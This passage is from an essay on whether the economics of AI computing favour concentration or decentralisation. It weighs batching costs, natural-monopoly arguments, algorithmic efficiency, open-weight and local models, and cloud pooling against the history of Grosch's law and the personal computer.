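| 10 | 25 ms | $2.50 |
| 125 | 25 ms | $0.20 |
| 500 | 100 ms | $0.20 |

Someone who rents the chip for one conversation at a time pays 125 times as much per token as a service with a full batch. That is a strong reason to share, similar to the case for time-sharing in the 1960s. But the saving stops growing at a batch of 125 requests, which a medium-sized company could supply, or one person running enough AI agents. Many newer models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, a design called mixture of experts. If the fraction is a sixteenth, the arithmetic per token shrinks to a sixteenth, and the saving grows until the batch reaches 2,000 requests. Even 2,000 requests is small for a service with millions of users. The example leaves out the memory each conversation needs, which limits the size of a batch.

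Some scholars have concluded from costs like these that AI tends toward natural monopoly. The legal scholar Tejas Narechania argued in 2022 that some machine-learning applications may be natural monopolies, where development costs are high and network effects strong. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argue that the market for the most capable general-purpose models tends toward natural monopoly because training costs a great deal, each further use costs very little, and one company can make several models more cheaply than several companies can. They expect one producer or a few, and suggest that these may need to be regulated like public utilities, the idea that had started the computer-utility debate. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) adds a feedback loop, in which use of a model produces data that improves it, which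 attracts more users. If the loop is strong enough, it pushes the market toward monopoly.

How much a monopoly would save depends on the size of the market. In the example above, two companies that split 100 trillion tokens would each spend $21 per million, while a monopoly would spend $11. If they split 10,000 trillion, they would each spend $1.20 per million, compared with $1.10 for a monopoly. Customers might pay the extra 9 percent to have a choice. The cost of inference is also harder to ignore than it was in 2023, because models now write long chains of reasoning before they answer.

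However, a growing market does not necessarily dilute development cost, because companies compete by spending more on the next model, and the cost of staying at the frontier can rise as fast as sales. Gundlach and colleagues reply that spending more may not protect a leader for long, since even drastic differences in spending eventually make only a modest difference to capability. By the follow-up paper's reasoning, that is true for work that needs only a certain level of capability, but not for work where customers keep paying for more.

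None of this requires one giant machine. Lockwood (2026), in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, argues that training no longer needs one. He worked on a huge Microsoft training cluster that produced a very large OpenAI model. OpenAI launched the model at 15 times the price per token of its mainstream one and withdrew it within months. The company's first reasoning model, probably trained on a smaller and older machine, was far more successful. Lockwood notes that a month on 10,000 chips does the same work as three days on 100,000 for about the same money, but a very large cluster is harder and costlier to build than several small ones. He says his argument is partly extrapolation and opinion, and he attributes the giant clusters still under construction mostly to sunk cost. OpenAI's loss has fallen sharply since then, which suggests that he wrote off larger-scale pretraining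 too early, unless better methods account for the whole fall.

Anthropic's disclosures support him on the size of single runs. Most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports a clarification that this figure includes reinforcement learning, though a reply there points out that the very largest models may have used more. At the speed and rental price of the chip in the batching example, 10^26 operations would cost about $100 million. Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A run of that size would therefore take about 1 percent of the quarter's spending, and the rest goes to serving customers and to research.

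### What plays the part of the microprocessor?

Better algorithms are the obvious candidate. If they improve sixfold a year, a capability that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $17 million next year and less than $500,000 in three years, before counting any improvement in chips. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's view that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in one training run.

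But the gain may be smaller for a small developer than for a large one. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a natural way to measure it. If a new model takes 3 × 10^25 operations and the previous year's methods would have needed 10^26 to match it, efficiency has improved 3.3-fold. But many methods help more in larger runs. In an example with made-up numbers, mixture of experts improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10^20 operations and fourfold at 10^25. A developer on a small budget would then gain much less than the measured rate.

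Finding new algorithms also takes computing power. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it to test ideas and generate training data. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models the rate of software progress as proportional to (labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. The exponents add up to 1, so in this model a laboratory with ten times the researchers and ten times the compute makes progress ten times as fast. That return on size is smaller than the squared return in Grosch's law but much larger than the scaling law gives for a single training run. The laboratory can also keep the results secret.

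Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of efficiency gains that reach every developer. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model of a given quality. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that each budget buys a better model than before. If efficiency rises tenfold, a developer with $1 million can do what used to take $10 million, but one with $1 billion can do what would have taken $10 billion. By the time the small developer reaches last year's frontier, the frontier has advanced. Pilz and colleagues expect leaders to discover new capabilities first for as long as this continues, and to pull further ahead if they also raise their spending or keep their methods private. The lead stops mattering where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits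 have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so spending more can barely improve them.

In the two-class example, by contrast, the microprocessor raised k for the microcomputer but not for the mainframe, and a mainframe's owner could not get the better k by spending more on mainframes. Large buyers took years to learn to do big jobs with racks of cheap processors. A better training method is not limited to one class of computer, so a large company can use it at once. That company often invented the method and may get more out of it than anyone else.

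Small models that learn from large ones come closer to being a new class of cheap machine. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, estimated that GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters and that GPT-4o, its better and cheaper successor, had about 200 billion. He credited this partly to distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to match a large one, for instance on text the large one has written. Distillation needs a large model to start from, whereas Digital Equipment did not need an IBM mainframe to design the PDP-8. In Erdil's account, the companies that owned the large models made the small ones. He also doubted that models would keep shrinking. He expected large models to benefit more than small ones from extra computation on hard problems, because small models may lose coherence over long tasks.

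## Is AI capability spreading as computing power did?

Some writers expect small models to move AI from data centers onto machines that people own, as the microcomputer did with computing. In *How AI's future will echo the rise of the PC*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, Ahn (2026) compares today's AI to the era of mainframes and terminals. Phones and laptops now come with chips for running neural networks, and small models keep improving. Ahn expects people to tailor AI to their own habits and files without sending either to a company. He also hopes for more varied AI, because if every investment firm took advice from the same central model, one blind spot could affect the whole market at once.

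He doesn't expect anyone to train a frontier model at home, though. Companies would still train those models, and individuals would adapt them. A thousand firms that customize the same base model may still share its blind spots, so the variety he wants also depends on how many companies train base models.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, is less confident. In *All Watched Over* (2026), he recalls the hobbyists of 1970s California, whose movement led to the Apple II. They thought small, cheap computers could free people from large institutions. Barak also sees a resemblance between AI and the mainframes of the 1960s, but he notes that AI systems are getting bigger and moving into ever larger data centers, the opposite of what happened to computers in the 1970s. He worries that control by a few companies, or by the AI itself, could be the "default path". He thinks people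 and legislators can still avoid that path, but only if they choose to, whereas Ahn treats decentralization as the way technologies often develop.

In *What's the Future of AI Language Models as a Decentralized Technology?*, an essay for the American Civil Liberties Union, Stanley (2025) uses other precedents, asking whether AI will be centralized like nuclear reactors or decentralized like solar cells. He names four developments that would favor local models: frontier models stop improving, small ones keep getting more efficient, specialized models prove more useful than general ones, or customers insist on privacy. Frontier models are still improving. Stanley argued in a companion essay, *Will Giant Companies Always Have a Monopoly on Top AI Models?* (2025), that the gains from larger base models had leveled off, but the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen sharply since then.

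Stanley also warns that a technology anyone can run may still end up being run mostly by a few companies. Anyone can set up an email server, but most people use Gmail or one of a few large rivals because that is easier. *The case against local LLMs* adds the example of electricity, which factories generated for themselves before they switched to the grid. All these writers argue in general terms, and no serious discussion of AI appears to apply Grosch's law by name.

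Analysts disagree about whether AI will become more concentrated as models spend more computation on each answer. High development costs favor a handful of big firms, but *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) suggests that smaller companies may have more room if the next hundredfold increase in computation goes into answering questions instead of pretraining. Stanley expects the opposite, because providers compete on speed and on how much text a model can take in at once, and both favor whoever has the most computing power. Both effects could occur together, with a newcomer spending less on development relative to its sales but needing more chips to serve each customer.

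### What a personal machine can answer

In *Intelligence per Watt* (2025), Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues at Stanford and Together AI tried to measure how much AI work could move to local models. They collected about a million questions: 500,000 real prompts to ChatGPT, 500,000 reasoning problems and 38,500 exam questions. They counted a model as local if it used no more than 20 billion parameters per token. On the chat prompts, a local model succeeded if an AI judge rated its answer at least as good as that of a much larger model. On the other questions, it had to get the right answer.

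The best local model succeeded on 23.2 percent of the questions in 2023, 48.7 percent in 2024 and 71.3 percent in 2025. But the comparison was easier than it sounds, because the large model in the chat test was Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model that trailed GPT-5 by six points on the reasoning and exam questions. The best local model of 2025, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, has 120 billion parameters in total, and the team ran it on an Apple desktop with 128 gigabytes of memory, far more than most people's computers have.

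Saad-Falcon and colleagues also give a higher figure, 88.7 percent, but they count a question as answered if any of more than 20 local models got it right. To match that figure, a user would have to know in advance which model to ask. Their results by type of question are inconsistent. In the main text, the best local model succeeds on 88.9 percent of chat prompts and 64.9 percent of reasoning problems, while an appendix gives 78.2 and 80.9 percent, which reverses the order.

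The questions leave out much of what people now use AI for. Each consisted of one message and one reply, with no more than 32,000 characters of input. The team also ran a small test of 245 agent tasks, in which a model uses tools or a computer terminal over many steps. One open model completed 37.5 percent of the terminal tasks on the Apple machine and 39.7 percent on a server with eight data-center chips, where it ran about 11 times as fast. Because this test compared the same model on two machines, it didn't measure how far a local model falls behind the frontier on long tasks, where small differences in reliability add up.

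Most of the progress came from better models. Accuracy per watt, the measure in the paper's title, rose 5.3-fold in two years. Better models contributed a factor of 3.1 and better chips a factor of 1.7. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) describes progress on hardware that hardly changed. The top MacBook Pro had 128 gigabytes of memory in both May 2024 and May 2026, but the score of the best open-weight model it could run rose from 10 to 47 on an index of benchmarks. Personal computers spread because chips became cheap, and each improvement meant buying a new machine, whereas a better AI model can often run on a machine its owner already has.

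### Open weights and personal hardware

Many people can download AI models that they have no means of running. Miles Brundage, who studies AI policy, said in 2026 that open-weight models trail closed ones by months, but that models that run on personal hardware trail those that run in data centers by years.

Measurements of the first gap support his view. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January, a gap of 8 points on its capabilities index, or about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag is longer in some fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, puts it at six to seven months for cybersecurity in October 2026 and about seven for a test of furniture assembly. The British government's AI institute estimated four to seven months for cybersecurity,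 according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

Public benchmarks may overstate how well open models perform. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months where the questions are public, but by eight to ten where they are private. Training models on material close to the public questions, deliberately or not, would produce such a difference.

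For personal hardware, Epoch AI gives a much shorter lag than Brundage does. Its latest estimate, from August 2025, is that one gaming chip costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. On the original page, copied by Longterm Wiki, Epoch warns that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks.

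The answer also depends on which device runs the model. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran a model with 4 billion parameters on an iPhone, where it answered 38 percent of the questions correctly and took 37 seconds per question. On the Apple desktop, the same model answered 44.5 percent correctly and took 3.5 seconds. A gap of years is plausible for the devices most people carry and for work harder than a benchmark question, but it is probably too pessimistic for short questions on an enthusiast's machine.

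Even a lag of months can leave a wide gap in capability. On Epoch AI's index, gpt-oss-120b scores about 141, a level OpenAI's o3-mini had reached six months earlier. Two days after gpt-oss-120b came out, OpenAI released GPT-5, which scores 150.

The two gaps affect different people. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even at half a byte per parameter it needs 1,400 gigabytes of memory. The largest desktop machine that Saad-Falcon and colleagues mention has 748. Eight data-center chips with 192 gigabytes each would just hold the model. Renting them at $3.60 an hour each, the rate in the earlier batching example, would cost about $21,000 a month.

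A hospital or a medium-sized company could pay that. It would then have a model that it could adapt to its own work and that Moonshot could not withdraw or alter. Hosting companies can also run the same model and compete on price. An individual would have to buy access from one of these hosts, which could read the messages, raise the price or close the account. The individual could switch hosts more easily than a customer of a closed model could switch providers, because another host could offer the identical model, but would still depend on somebody's data center. Releasing the weights of such a model therefore spreads control among organizations much more than among individuals.

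Control of the hardware is not spreading in the same way. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, companies own 80 percent of AI supercomputers, and governments' share has declined. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic appear to be adding computing power faster than the industry as a whole, which would increase their share of the total.

### The case for shared hardware

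In *No, local models will not win*, Goedecke (2026) argues that most inference will stay in data centers however good open-weight models become, because people use the strongest model they can afford and their expectations rise with it. In a year a laptop may run something as good as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's 2026 models, but by then people will find it too weak, just as hardly anyone would go back to GPT-4 today.

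Shared hardware is also more efficient. A home machine serves one person, so it has few requests to batch, and a gaming chip does less per watt than a data-center chip. Goedecke's rough estimate is that these two differences together make home hardware about thirty times less efficient, and measurements by Saad-Falcon and colleagues support it. Running the same models one question at a time, an NVIDIA data-center chip achieved 1.4 times the accuracy per watt of an Apple machine. It also finished sooner, so its accuracy per unit of energy was 1.6 to 2.3 times as high. Serving 64 requests at once improved that figure another 11 to 20 times. For gpt-oss-120b, the chip and the batching together increased accuracy per unit of energy by a factor of 31.

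How much this matters depends on how heavily someone uses the machine. By the same figures, a question to gpt-oss-120b on the Apple desktop takes about 17,000 joules, or 0.07 cents' worth of electricity at 15 cents a kilowatt-hour. A person who asks 100 questions a day would pay about $2 a month, and cutting that to 7 cents is little reason to give up a computer they already own. Goedecke estimates $50 to $300 a month in electricity for heavier users, and for someone who keeps several agents running all day, the data center is clearly the better choice.

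His claim about what users want is more open to dispute, because many tasks stop needing the best model. A model that can reword an email or summarize a letter well enough this year can still do so next year, however much the best models improve. In Saad-Falcon and colleagues' reading of the history of computing, work moved to personal computers once those machines met users' needs, even though mainframes were still more powerful. Goedecke rejects the possibility that a small model will become good enough for everything. He writes that today's best models can do frontier mathematics but still can't reorganize a large body of code as well as he can. That is a good reason for a programmer to keep paying for the best model, but a weaker one for someone who mostly asks for recipes and letters.

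But a task that needs only a small model doesn't have to run at home. Goedecke advises people who want a small model to use one in a data center, where it uses less energy. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a system that sends easy questions to small models on personal machines and hard ones to a large model in a data center. The system cut costs by 59 percent if it picked the right model 80 percent of the time. They acknowledge that most of the benefit comes from using smaller models, and they based their cost figures on the prices that online hosts charge. A company could save as much by running the small models in its own data center.

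People therefore need some other reason to run AI locally, such as privacy, independence from a provider, or offline use. Selwyn found that managers in the 1960s bought small computers for similar reasons even when large ones were better value. Goedecke accepts these reasons for local AI but expects them to matter only to a niche. However, he thinks that within five years most people may talk to a small model on their phone or laptop that passes hard tasks to a data center.

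### Platforms and clouds

Personal computers spread to millions of desks, but a few companies soon controlled what ran on them. In *Technological Competition and the Structure of the Computer Industry* (1999), Timothy Bresnahan and Shane Greenstein analyze how this happened in terms of platforms, which are sets of standard components around which buyers and sellers organize their work. Customers buy programs and learn skills that are useful on only one platform, and software companies write for the platform with the most customers, so each part of the market tends to settle on very few platforms.

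When IBM launched its personal computer in 1981, it bought the processor from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft, and both companies could sell to other manufacturers. Rivals soon made compatible machines, and competition among them drove prices down. But nearly all these machines needed Microsoft's software and a processor based on Intel's design. A US court found in 1999 that Microsoft had held more than 90 percent of the market for operating systems on such computers every year for a decade.

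Microsoft's power did not depend on large computers being better value than small ones, so the failure of Grosch's law did not prevent it. A company that supplied the model on most people's phones could gain a similar position. If the model's weights were open, the company would have less power because it could not take back copies people had already downloaded, but it could stop releasing new models.

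Much computing work later moved back to large data centers, especially after Amazon began renting out computers by the hour in 2006. Cloud computing resembles the computer utility of the 1960s, but it runs on descendants of the cheap machines that ended the mainframe's advantage. A cloud company's economies of scale come from owning many machines. It buys chips and electricity in bulk, often at a discount, and spreads the fixed cost of software and security over all its customers. It also keeps its machines busier than most customers could, because one customer's peak often falls when another's demand is low.

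To see how much the last of these can save, suppose each customer needs one server on average, with a standard deviation of one server. A customer who wants to cover demand three standard deviations above average has to buy four servers. If the demands of n customers vary independently, the standard deviation of their total demand is √n, so a cloud company that serves them all needs n + 3√n servers for the same margin.

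| Customers | Servers needed | Servers per customer | Average share in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4.00 | 25% |
| 100 | 130 | 1.30 | 77% |
| 10,000 | 10,300 | 1.03 | 97% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,003,000 | 1.003 | 99.7% |

Going from one customer to 100 cuts the cost per customer by two-thirds, a scale exponent of about 1.3. Going from 100 to 10,000 cuts it by another 21 percent, an exponent of 1.05, and further growth saves almost nothing. Under Grosch's law the exponent stays at 2, so every hundredfold increase in spending makes an operation a hundred times cheaper. Savings from bulk discounts and shared fixed costs also run out eventually, because the company still has to pay for each server. In practice, many customers are busy at the same hours, which reduces the gain from pooling.

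This leaves room for several large cloud companies, and a big firm with steady demand may do just as well with its own servers. A small customer with uneven demand saves a lot by using the cloud, even when hardware gets cheaper. If the price of a server halves, the customer who needs four servers and the cloud company that needs 1.03 per customer both pay half as much as before, so the cloud is still almost four times cheaper.
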